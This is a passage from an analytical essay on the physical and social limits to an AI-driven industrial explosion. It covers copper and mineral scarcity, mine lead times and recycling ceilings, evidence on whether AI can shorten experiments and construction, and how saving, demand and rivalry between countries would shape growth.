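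An economy fifty times today's size, roughly the most the planet's heat limit allows, could have only about a fifth as much copper per unit of industry as today. Some of the reduction would be easy. According to Flanagan, buildings account for 42 per cent of American copper use and industrial machinery for only 7 per cent. Copper can be replaced by plastic in water pipes and by optical fibre in telephone networks.

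### The mineralogical barrier

In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that the cost of scarce metals would eventually jump instead of rising smoothly. In copper ore, the metal forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so extracting them means breaking down the crystals chemically. Skinner thought that little copper lay in rock between these two types. The divide, known as the mineralogical barrier, is probably at about 0.1 per cent copper, and extracting copper from rock below it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

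By Binder's figures, producing a kilogram of copper now takes about 37 million joules. Producing it from ordinary rock would take 100 to 1,000 times as much. At today's output of 23 million tonnes a year, that would be 85 to 850 EJ a year, or from about a seventh of the world's present energy use to more than all of it. A civilisation using 1 PW would need at most 3 per cent of its supply for this, but producing fifty times as much copper would take between 13 and 135 per cent.

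The chemical part of Skinner's argument is sound, because grinding cannot separate an atom from a crystal. The gap between the two forms is less certain. Companies have little reason to survey rock that is too poor to mine, so little is known about how much copper lies near the barrier. The size of the jump is also an estimate, since no commercial plant extracts copper from common rock.

### Aluminium, iron and oil

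Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. It conducts 61 per cent as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one, but weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to make as copper, so the metal in the two cables takes about the same energy to make. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones, which matters mainly where space is tight.

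Aluminium and iron have no mineralogical barrier. Aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the crust, and refiners could turn to clay if they used up the best ore. Iron ore contains between 30 and 65 per cent iron, so even at ten times today's extraction, Binder expects the equipment needed per tonne to rise by a factor of at most 1.4. *Rock-to-Metal Ratio* reports that miners can use iron and aluminium at one to ten times their average concentration in the crust, but need platinum and gold at 100 to 1,000 times theirs.

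Oil is much closer to its limit than metal is, partly because people burn oil, whereas most metal stays in use. The world has extracted about half of its recoverable oil and has about 1.5 trillion barrels left. Binder estimates that a third of past consumption, some 500 billion barrels, went into building today's factories, roads and equipment. Quadrupling the economy by the same methods would mean building three more copies of all this, which would use up the remaining oil and leave none for transport or heating. Companies can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, but a fast-growing industry would do better to switch to electricity.

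### Materials for a solar economy

The switch would itself require minerals. The table uses Binder's design for a lightweight solar power system with batteries and long power lines. The generous assumption is that the system could use the world's entire reserves of each element.

| Element | Main use in the design | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out |
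|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing crystals | 0.31 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing crystals | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | Crystals and contacts | 1.2 | 6 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | Batteries | 26 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | Light-absorbing crystals | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | Batteries and pylons | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

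Binder gives looser limits. He estimates that tin would limit panels to about 1 PW, while copper would let them cover most of the world's land. The copper limit holds only if miners also find and extract nearly all the undiscovered deposits. He doesn't discuss nickel, but its reserves would run out at about the same point as tin's.

Iodine and caesium would run short first, after fewer than two doublings of today's energy use. The sea contains plenty of iodine, but only about 0.06 grams per tonne, so getting enough for 100 TW would mean processing some 150,000 cubic kilometres of seawater. Caesium has no comparable backup source, though Binder thinks engineers could design the crystals without it. Ordinary silicon panels need neither element, but they take far longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

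### How quickly mines could open

Even a plentiful metal can limit growth if new mines take a long time to open. A new copper mine takes about 17 years from discovery to production, according to *Acid test*, a trade-press account of the IEA's latest report on minerals. An industry that doubled every year with that delay would need about 131,000 mines in preparation for each one in operation. With a two-year delay, it would need three.

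Much of the 17 years goes on exploration, studies, finance and permits. Peru's Tía María project lost its permit in April 2026 and regained it 11 days later, and legal disputes have held up the large Resolution project in the United States. Expanding an existing mine avoids some of this, but expansion now costs 65 per cent more per tonne of new capacity than in 2020. Average copper grades have fallen by 40 per cent since 1991. Only 5 per cent of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years were found in the last decade.

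The IEA expects planned mines to supply about 25 per cent less copper than the world will need in 2035, down from the 30 per cent shortfall it forecast a year earlier. The expected shortfall is due to too few mining projects, since the reserves are more than large enough. Investment could close much of the gap, and *Acid test* estimates that meeting copper demand through 2040 would cost roughly $310 billion.

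Lithium shows how fast mining has grown when demand was strong. According to USGS, production rose from 6,100 tonnes in 1994 (excluding the United States) to 290,000 tonnes in 2025, doubling about every five and a half years, though from a tiny base.

Many present shortages come from politics and processing. The IEA's list of the most exposed materials includes gallium, germanium, tungsten, graphite and the rare earths used in magnets, mainly because a few countries refine most of the supply. Several minor metals are by-products of copper, zinc or lead, so a growing industry would get more of them as it mined more of those metals. It would run short of a by-product if demand for it grew faster than output of the main metal.

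### Scrap, the seabed and asteroids

Recycling would help little during rapid growth, because today's scrap comes from the smaller economy of the past. If products last L years and demand doubles every T years, scrap can supply at most

2^(−L/T)

of current demand. For products that last 30 years, this is 55 per cent when demand doubles every 35 years, but only a billionth when it doubles every year. Solar panels that lasted a single year could supply half the material for their replacements and additions even at the faster pace.

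In practice, recycling falls well short of these ceilings. According to Flanagan, old products supplied only about 7 per cent of American copper consumption in 2025. The IEA expects average recycling rates for the main energy minerals to rise from about 10 per cent to nearly 20 per cent by 2040. It also suggests that recycling could reduce the need for new copper and cobalt mines by 40 per cent by 2050 if countries met their climate pledges.

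Seabed mining could add greatly to supplies of nickel and cobalt. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific has an estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock lying 4 to 6 kilometres down. They contain about 270 million tonnes of nickel, nearly twice the reserves on land, and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, over four times the reserves on land. Their 230 million tonnes of copper would last ten years at today's rate of mining. Nobody had mined the nodules commercially by 2025, mainly because international rules were unfinished.

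Asteroids would be a better source of nickel than of copper. Iron meteorites, which are pieces of metallic asteroids, typically contain about 7 per cent nickel but only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent copper, far less than the ore in any copper mine. A solid metal asteroid one kilometre across would hold almost 300 million tonnes of nickel, but only about as much copper as the world mines in ten days. The largest asteroid sample any mission has brought to Earth weighed about 120 grams.

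### Can higher costs always buy more?

Some ecological economists object that replacing one deposit with a poorer one hides a permanent loss. *Thermodynamic Rarity and Recyclability of Raw Materials in the Energy Transition* measures this loss in exergy, the part of energy that can do useful work. Geological processes concentrated metals into ores, and if people scatter those metals, their descendants will have to do that work themselves. The paper therefore proposes a measure of a mineral's value that includes the exergy needed to concentrate it again from average rock.

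The second law of thermodynamics accounts for little of that energy. The minimum work needed to separate a dilute substance is about RT ln(1/x) per mole, where R is the gas constant, T the temperature and x the substance's share of the atoms. For copper in ordinary rock this is about 0.45 million joules per kilogram, roughly 1 per cent of the energy copper production uses today. Nearly all the energy goes into crushing rock and breaking crystals apart, so *Thermodynamic Rarity* counts the energy used by real processes instead of the theoretical minimum. Better methods could reduce this energy use, though nobody knows by how much.

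Using an element doesn't necessarily scatter it either. Copper cable is far richer in copper than ore is, and Binder's discarded solar film would be nearly 3 per cent iodine by weight. The objection applies most strongly to metals that manufacturers mix into alloys or use in trace amounts, and to products that nobody collects.

Economists also reply that buyers switch to other materials as prices rise, and that most products need little of any scarce metal. Copper makes up 10 to 15 per cent of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so tripling its price would make them 20 to 30 per cent more expensive. Tripling the price of rare earths would add 0.1 per cent to the price of a car. But buyers can switch only where a plentiful substitute exists.

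For the first few doublings, then, scarcity would mainly raise costs. Binder puts the growth rate of an automated economy at 0.79 per year if it runs its plants as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance. He estimates that poorer ores would lower that rate by about 0.02, which would lengthen the doubling time by roughly a week. His estimates stop at a tenfold economy, a little over three doublings. Beyond that, copper might reach Skinner's barrier, and tin and nickel would depend on deposits that nobody has yet shown to be worth mining.

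Caesium could limit the new solar panels much earlier, as could iodine if extracting it from seawater proved too expensive. It is also uncertain whether there would be enough dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps strong magnets working at high temperatures. Miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths to get it, and the alternative, ordinary ferrite magnets, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. The world mines 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough for under 20 GW of one type of equipment for making hydrogen, though another type needs none. Gold may be the hardest to replace in electronics. A reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces.

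## Whether intelligence can replace experiments and construction time

Many ways to get around a mineral shortage depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as solar crystals without caesium or a cheap way to extract copper from ordinary rock. Superintelligent AI could think about such problems far faster than people. But engineers also spend time waiting for samples to bake, prototypes to fail, concrete to set and officials to approve plans. How much AI could speed up a technology's development therefore depends on how much of the development time is spent thinking rather than waiting.

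### Thinking and waiting

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the problem with a three-hour shopping trip. Two of the hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts those two hours to 12 minutes, but the shopper still spends an hour choosing groceries, so the trip is only 2.5 times as fast. If waiting makes up a share w of a project and thinking becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

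1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |

Much faster thinking makes little difference once waiting takes up most of the remaining time. This idea is central to the forecast for advanced AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and lists five things that would still limit them: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

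Amodei guesses that such AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks the rate of important discoveries could rise tenfold or more, because a few skilled people make most of them, often years after they became possible. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because some experiments must follow others and each takes time. By the formula above, research could speed up a hundredfold only if less than 1 per cent of the time it now takes is spent waiting.

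These are guesses, as Amodei says, and they concern biology. He mentions manufacturing and energy among AI's uses but doesn't estimate how fast either would change. His general point still applies to them, because a new alloy or reactor also needs tests. He also expects AI to get around many of the limits eventually, for example by inventing better instruments. In an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader doubts that anyone could be confident that most of the limits are unavoidable. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly AI would shorten the waiting.

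*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would greatly reduce the time needed for experiments and construction. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, devise a faster test, run many rough tests at once, or build a device that works whichever guess turns out to be right. The book's website cites the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. They finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because better methods and machines let them map most of the genome in the last two years. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they notice it, but the project still took 13 years, and researchers spent much of that time developing the machines.

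The website's other main example is Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. It says astronomers took eight years to test the theory and that the wait did not delay any real progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Einstein’s Speed* claims that Einstein used the orbit of Mercury only to check an answer he had reached by other means. But the eight years are counted from a 1911 calculation that gave half the correct bending of starlight. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, after about two years working with incorrect equations, which he abandoned partly because they did not match Mercury's orbit. Observation therefore helped him reach the theory, but astronomers had made that observation decades earlier, whereas a steelmaker trying a new furnace lining usually has no such record to consult.

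Solar panels show how a good test can replace a long one. Binder's plastic film has to survive a year outdoors, and nobody could simply wait a year before each change in the design. Engineers can instead heat samples, which speeds up many kinds of chemical damage by a factor of

exp[(E/k_B)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the energy barrier to the reaction, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the working and testing temperatures in kelvin. Suppose the panel works at 45 °C and the test runs at 85 °C. If the barrier is 0.7 electronvolts, a year's damage takes three weeks. If it is 0.5, it takes nearly seven. The engineers must know the barrier, and the heat must not cause some new kind of damage. A superintelligent chemist would probably be much better at judging both, but would still have to wait some weeks to find out whether it was right.

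### Estimating one technology at a time

The answer will differ between a solar film and a fusion reactor, so Epoch AI proposes making a separate estimate for each technology. A researcher would define the technology exactly, for example as a probe that lands near another star and builds copies of itself. They would then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and estimate how long the work would take. One suggested assumption is that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on a single H100, a chip common in data centres. Changing the assumptions would show which ones affect the estimate.

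Epoch AI responds to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by suggesting a lower bound on what it could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This gives no upper limit, since smarter AIs might complete a project that is too hard for expert-level AIs.

Epoch AI cites Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites, along with Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, as evidence that such studies can succeed. Clarke worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals round nearly the whole world, about 19 years before anyone did it. Epoch AI chose both examples because they succeeded, and neither is much evidence of how long AI would take. The delays were partly due to the wait for rockets powerful enough to launch Clarke's satellites and the scarce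 funding for rocket research in the decades after Tsiolkovsky's calculation.

Epoch AI knows of only one public study that comes close to its proposal, Binder's design for a solar power system. Even in that study, the factory construction times are an AI system's guesses. Studies of this kind can include careful physics and still lack measurements of how long construction takes.

### Predicted materials and real ones

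AI has greatly sped up the thinking involved in finding new materials, so this field is a good place to look for measurements. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system that predicts crystal structures. It proposed 2.2 million, of which about 380,000 should be stable, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). A crystal counts as stable here if its calculated energy is lower than that of any mixture of other substances made from the same atoms.

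The calculation assumes that every kind of atom has its own place in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same places at random, which can make a different material with different properties. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80 to 84 per cent of GNoME's structures would be disordered in this way, against 25 to 31 per cent in the older Materials Project database. GNoME contains more compounds of four or five elements, which are more prone to this disorder, but even among compounds of three elements its share is 59 to 65 per cent, compared with 35 to 39 per cent in the Alexandria database.

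*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found seventeen GNoME structures that chemists had recently made. That is a tiny part of the total, but nobody has tried to make most of the others, so it isn't a success rate. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions directly by trying to make 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project, Alexandria and a third public database, all predicted to be stable or nearly so. The team melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and examined the results with X-rays.

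| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A new compound in a predicted structure | 3 |
| The predicted structure, but already known or close to a known compound | 3 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A crystal with elements at least partly mixed | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something unclear, but not the predicted structure | 4 |

Only three of the 34 attempts therefore gave a new material that a database had predicted. One of the two compounds that formed a different structure was also new in that form. Di Gianluca and colleagues chose arc melting because it is cheap and fast, so some of the failed attempts might succeed with another method. Even with this fast method, they held the annealed samples at 1,000 °C for a week, which a better prediction would not have shortened.

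Better predictions could still prevent many wasted weeks. A separate model, which estimates the probability of disorder from the chemical formula, gave 0.2 or less for each of the three new compounds and over 0.5 for nine of the ten targets that turned into disordered versions of the prediction. Choosing targets well also helped Gautier and colleagues, who had earlier stayed within one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 new compounds they attempted. In another study of predicted sulphides and selenides, all 15 attempts failed.

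Automating laboratory work has not settled whether intelligence can replace experiments. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its robots mix and heat powders while software plans the recipes and identifies the products. Chemistry World reports that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and was said to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the compounds were new. About two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and chemists had already reported most of the rest.

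Szymanski and colleagues' *Author Correction* says that "new" meant new to the laboratory's software. After checking the data by hand, they confirmed 36 successes and found four others inconclusive. They count partly disordered versions as successes, but Di Gianluca and colleagues do not. A-Lab made hundreds of samples quickly, but its software was much less reliable at identifying them. The argument over its results lasted far longer than the 17 days of experiments.

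Newer AI has similar trouble. A laboratory made a material proposed by MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures, but a later analysis described in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) identifies the product as one of a known family of disordered materials. Chemists had already made that material in 1971. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test from the start-up Discovered Materials, seven language models from 2026 searched for materials that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. All seven found candidates that looked stable in calculations, but only one candidate had a plausible recipe for making it. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) blame scarce data and the difficulty of making the predicted materials, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical knowledge.

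### Laboratories that run themselves

AI has a better record at improving processes that already work. OpenAI's GPT-5 controlled an automated laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks to look for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40 per cent lower cost per gram than the best earlier method, with 27 per cent more protein per litre. This took 36,000 experiments over six months, or about 200 a day, according to R&D World. The Decoder described the results as measurable but the limitations as significant.

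Chemists have made similar progress with Maria, an AI system that the company Molecule.one has connected to a robotic laboratory. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes 10,080 reactions run in two rounds to improve a reaction that drug makers use. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients and got higher yields for 11 of them. People still approved the experiments and corrected some procedures.

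In a project by Google and Molecule.one in October 2026, an AI had an idea for a new reaction within three days and later planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*. The whole project, from the first instruction to a tested reaction, took a month, so planning the experiments a thousand times faster would have saved only about half an hour.

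Better planning might have saved much more. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that nearly all 384 experiments combined two incompatible ingredients, a problem neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed. Running so many tests at once helped little because nearly all shared the same mistake. Luckily, one experiment left out the troublesome ingredient and worked. After the team replaced that ingredient, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, followed by six of seven in a final round.

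Choosing experiments carefully can keep their number small. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), Takahara, Nishio and colleagues let language models run equipment that grows thin films of a battery material. The system tested conditions it predicted would fail as well as ones it predicted would work. In 18 experiments, it found that good crystals grew only between about 650 and 690 °C. This was a much simpler search than Ginkgo's, so comparing the numbers of experiments doesn't show which system is more efficient.

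Giving robots their instructions also takes time. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* says automation lets the laboratory's researchers do 5 to 10 times as many experiments as they could by hand, but that a scientist and an engineer may need weeks to set one up. The laboratory has built an AI system to translate a scientist's request into instructions for the robot. Smarter software could largely remove this setup delay, unlike the hours a sample spends in a furnace.

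### Fusion, mining and grids

AI has learned to control fusion machines that people had already built. In 2022 Google DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory trained a system in simulation to adjust the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber that holds hot gas, or plasma, in place. The system then held the plasma in several shapes on the real machine. In 2024 researchers at Princeton reported a system that could predict one type of plasma instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it. These results support the view that simulation can replace some experiments, at least where the physics is understood well enough to simulate.

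DeepMind is working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to plan how to run SPARC, the company's test reactor, by simulating many ways of operating it. That could save months of trial and error once the reactor starts. But the simulations don't speed up magnet production, and they can't reveal a problem they don't model.

AI can also shorten mineral exploration, which is one of many steps in producing a metal. The American company KoBold Metals uses machine learning to combine old maps, drilling records and new surveys and decide where to drill next. Its best-known project is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, which earlier explorers had found. KoBold's drilling showed how large and rich the deposit is, but the company does not expect to produce copper there until the 2030s. Even if AI could find deposits instantly, companies would still have to obtain permits, dig the shaft and build the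 mill.

On power grids, AI mostly helps people get more from existing equipment. Google reported in 2019 that forecasting the output of its wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20 per cent. Gains like this can happen only once or twice, because forecasting cannot raise a wind farm's output beyond what the wind provides.

### Robots outside the laboratory

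Laboratory robots work with standard containers in known positions, but a building site changes every hour, and a repair crew rarely knows what it will find behind a panel. In 2025 humanoid robots were still far from able to do such work.

Independent tests are scarce, and many use simulated robots. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by researchers at Stanford University, teams competed to control a simulated robot in 50 household tasks. The winning team scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. A real kitchen would be harder in some ways, since objects slip and sensors fail. Household chores differ from construction work, but both require long sequences of actions in places that nobody has arranged for a robot.

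Companies report better results for narrow jobs. The robot maker Figure says its humanoids loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in 2025, contributing to 30,000 cars. The robots repeated one task at a fixed station, so this is weak evidence about whether they could install pipes in a half-finished building. AI is improving fast enough that results from 2025 may be a poor guide to what robots can do a few years later. For now, though, people would have to do most of the building, with AI directing them.

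### How long building takes

Construction times vary so much for similar projects that nature can't be responsible for most of them.

| Project | Time | Main causes of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| US power plant, from grid application to operation (first half of 2026) | 4.8 years (median) | Studies, agreements, permits, construction |
| Large power transformer, from order to delivery (US, 2025) | About 2.5 years | Too few factories |
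| Large gas turbine, ordered in 2026 | About 4 years | Too few factories |
| Large data centre | Usually 1.5–2 years, 122 days at the fastest | Construction, power supply |
| Large factory | Usually 1–2 years, 168 days for Tesla in Shanghai | Construction, permits |

The 4.8-year figure for power plants comes from Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). It covers only projects that reached operation, and most never do. In the first half of 2026, developers withdrew 245 GW of proposed plants, leaving 1,919 GW in the queue. A large solar farm takes about a year to build, so solar developers spend nearly four of the 4.8 years on things other than construction.

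Much of that time is paperwork, which used to take less time. A Berkeley Lab study reported in PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* found that connection studies and agreements took an average of 33 months in 2010 and 56 months in 2023. Texas was faster, partly because federal connection rules don't apply to its grid. The national median has since started to fall, from 5.5 years for plants completed in 2025. Interconnection.fyi credits a federal reform with getting unpromising projects out of the queue sooner, after a median of 21 months, down from 40 in 2024.

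The fastest projects avoided much of the usual waiting. Elon Musk's company xAI got its Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days in 2024 by using an empty factory building and bringing in mobile gas turbines. This led to a dispute over pollution permits. Tesla built its Shanghai plant from scratch, but had strong support from the local government. Human crews did the work in both cases, and their speed suggests that organisation and permission account for over half the time it normally takes to build a large plant.

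### Which delays AI could remove

Legal delays depend least on intelligence. An AI system could write a flawless application in a minute, but a 60-day public consultation would still take 60 days. Governments can choose to shorten the process, as the American grid reform did without AI. Companies can also avoid the queue by generating their own power.

Organisational delays look much easier for AI to remove. The grid operator in the central United States took nearly two years to complete part of a connection study that automated software later reproduced in ten days. Waiting lists for transformers and turbines are harder to shorten. They exist because orders exceed what present factories can make, so somebody has to build more factories, find trained workers for them and believe that demand will last. AI could help with the planning, but robots that could do the skilled work would help much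 more.

Most physical delays are short. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, though builders continue working above it long before then and can often use steel instead. Furnace linings need weeks of slow heating. Chips spend about three months in production. A deep mine shaft takes around a year because crews can advance only a few metres a day. None of these delays would prevent an industry from doubling every year or two, but together they make it hard to believe that anything like today's factories could double every few weeks.

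Physical delays add up when engineers must learn from one machine before they can design the next. Suppose a new kind of reactor needs five successive prototypes, and robots take a year to build and test each one. Development would take five years even if the thinking took no time. By then, an industry that doubled every year with existing technology would be 32 times as large. The earliest doublings would therefore have to rely mainly on equipment that engineers already know how to build, or on products such as solar film that they can test in weeks.

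## Whether societies would choose such growth

Even if engineers know how to build everything an expanding industry needs, the industry will grow only if its owners reinvest much of its output and governments let them build. Binder's central growth rate of 0.59 per year, a doubling every 14 months, assumes owners reinvest all of the output.

### Who would want so many goods

A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that companies make things because someone ultimately wants to use them. The reader asked "who is buying a car every other day?" and argued that if people stay in control, output can grow only as fast as their wants.

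Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is enough unmet need for output to double a few times. But people who lose their wages to robots may be unable to pay for the extra goods. Imas describes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* how output could then fall. If most people have no money and the robots' owners already have all they want, firms cut production and investment, even though their factories could make far more.

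Factories could also buy from one another. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery alone make up over a third of output. Another commenter compared this to building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the local animals want the products. Growth doesn't physically require consumer demand, but somebody must still want the factories. The commenters suggested that this demand could come from arms races, which have no natural end, or from owners who want to remake the world to suit an ideology or religion. The first reader called these special cases rather than the normal continuation of today's economy.

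Owners with unlimited aims may be special cases, but a few of them could sustain the growth if nobody stopped them, because starting with a tiny investment would delay a self-financing industry by only several years.

Computing, a more ordinary use, could take up a lot of industrial capacity, but only if demand for it kept rising as chips became more efficient.

### How much people would save

People who did want more goods would still have to decide how much to consume now and how much to turn into factories. The mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out a rule for this in 1928, which *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* gives as

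r = δ + ηg

In an automated economy, r is the return on reinvested output, which equals the fastest possible growth rate. The growth rate of consumption is g. Impatience is δ, which can include the chance that a catastrophe will prevent anyone from enjoying the future. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If η is 1.5, doubling what people have makes one more unit worth about a third as much to them. The right-hand side is the return people need before they will put off consuming. Solving for growth gives

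g = (r − δ)/η

Binder uses this rule to lower his growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, a doubling time of 2.2 years. Setting impatience, δ, at 0.1 and η at 1.5 reproduces all four of his rates for different working hours to within 0.01. Owners would then reinvest a little over half the output. An impatience of 10 per cent a year is high by economists' usual standards, though Binder notes that political instability or the risk of disaster could justify a high figure.

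The table applies the rule to the 0.59 rate.

| η | Doubling time if δ = 0.01 | Doubling time if δ = 0.1 | Doubling time if δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 14 years | 24 years |

Binder cites estimates of η between about 1 and 2, and a survey in which more than 200 economists gave an average answer of 1.35. These estimates come from economies where consumption grows by a few per cent a year. The reader who asked about cars was in effect predicting that η would become much larger as people grew richer, as in the last row. The estimates can't rule that out, because nobody has observed people whose consumption doubles every two years.

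Low saving would slow growth in the early years less than one might expect. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder limits the share of output that his planner can invest, and this limit covers replacing worn-out equipment. As before, he measures the size of the economy by its energy output and assumes that factories run round the clock.

| Most the planner may invest | First doubling, no construction delays | First doubling, half-year delays | Next doubling, half-year delays |
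|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% of output | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% of output | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

With no construction delays, even limiting investment to 20 per cent of output gives a first doubling in under six years. At first, a shortage of machinery holds the economy back more than a shortage of savings does, so investing more than about 70 per cent brings no further gain. American private investment is now about 18 per cent of output, so a 30 per cent rate would be a large change for the United States, though not for China.

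### What slower growth would cost a country

Ramsey's rule describes one planner with no rivals. Suppose two countries start with equal industries that could each grow at 0.8 per year. The first reinvests everything and the second reinvests half, so it grows at 0.4. After t years, the first country's output exceeds the second's by a factor of

e^((0.8 − 0.4)t)

This comes to 2.2 after two years, 7.4 after five and 55 after ten. A head start has a similar effect. If both countries doubled their output every year, one that began two years earlier would always produce four times as much as the other.

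A country that built only factories would grow faster than a rival that also made weapons, but it would at first be less well armed. If the rival spent a quarter of its output on arms for two years, it would have weapons worth about nine months of its original output. The first country could then produce the same amount in eight weeks if its factories could switch to arms at once. Real factories would take longer to retool, and the country would be vulnerable in the meantime, but its rival still could not safely ignore the growth in its factories.

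If the slower country started to reinvest everything after two years, the gap would stay at 2.2 instead of widening. Moderate restraint is therefore much less dangerous for a country that watches its rivals closely and can speed up when they do.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for complete world domination. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain such an advantage by growing, without attacking anybody. He calls his conclusions tentative and leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

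His argument needs growth that accelerates as an economy gets larger. He uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so twice the output means twice the growth rate. Suppose one group of countries starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest have 40 per cent. By the time the larger group has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger produces 86 per cent of the total. After it has grown 100-fold, it produces 98 per cent. If both grew at the same constant rate, as in Binder's model with fixed technology, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

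Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks a country or trading bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. He also thinks the United States might reach about 70 per cent by itself if AI increased the country's share of output as much as industrialisation increased Britain's.

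Cutting off trade would damage economies, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a determined government might accept the loss.

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Followers can take apart a robot to learn how it works, or train their own AI on another AI's answers. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign firms build, and new industry would grow abroad. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, most likely through allied export controls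 aimed at authoritarian states.

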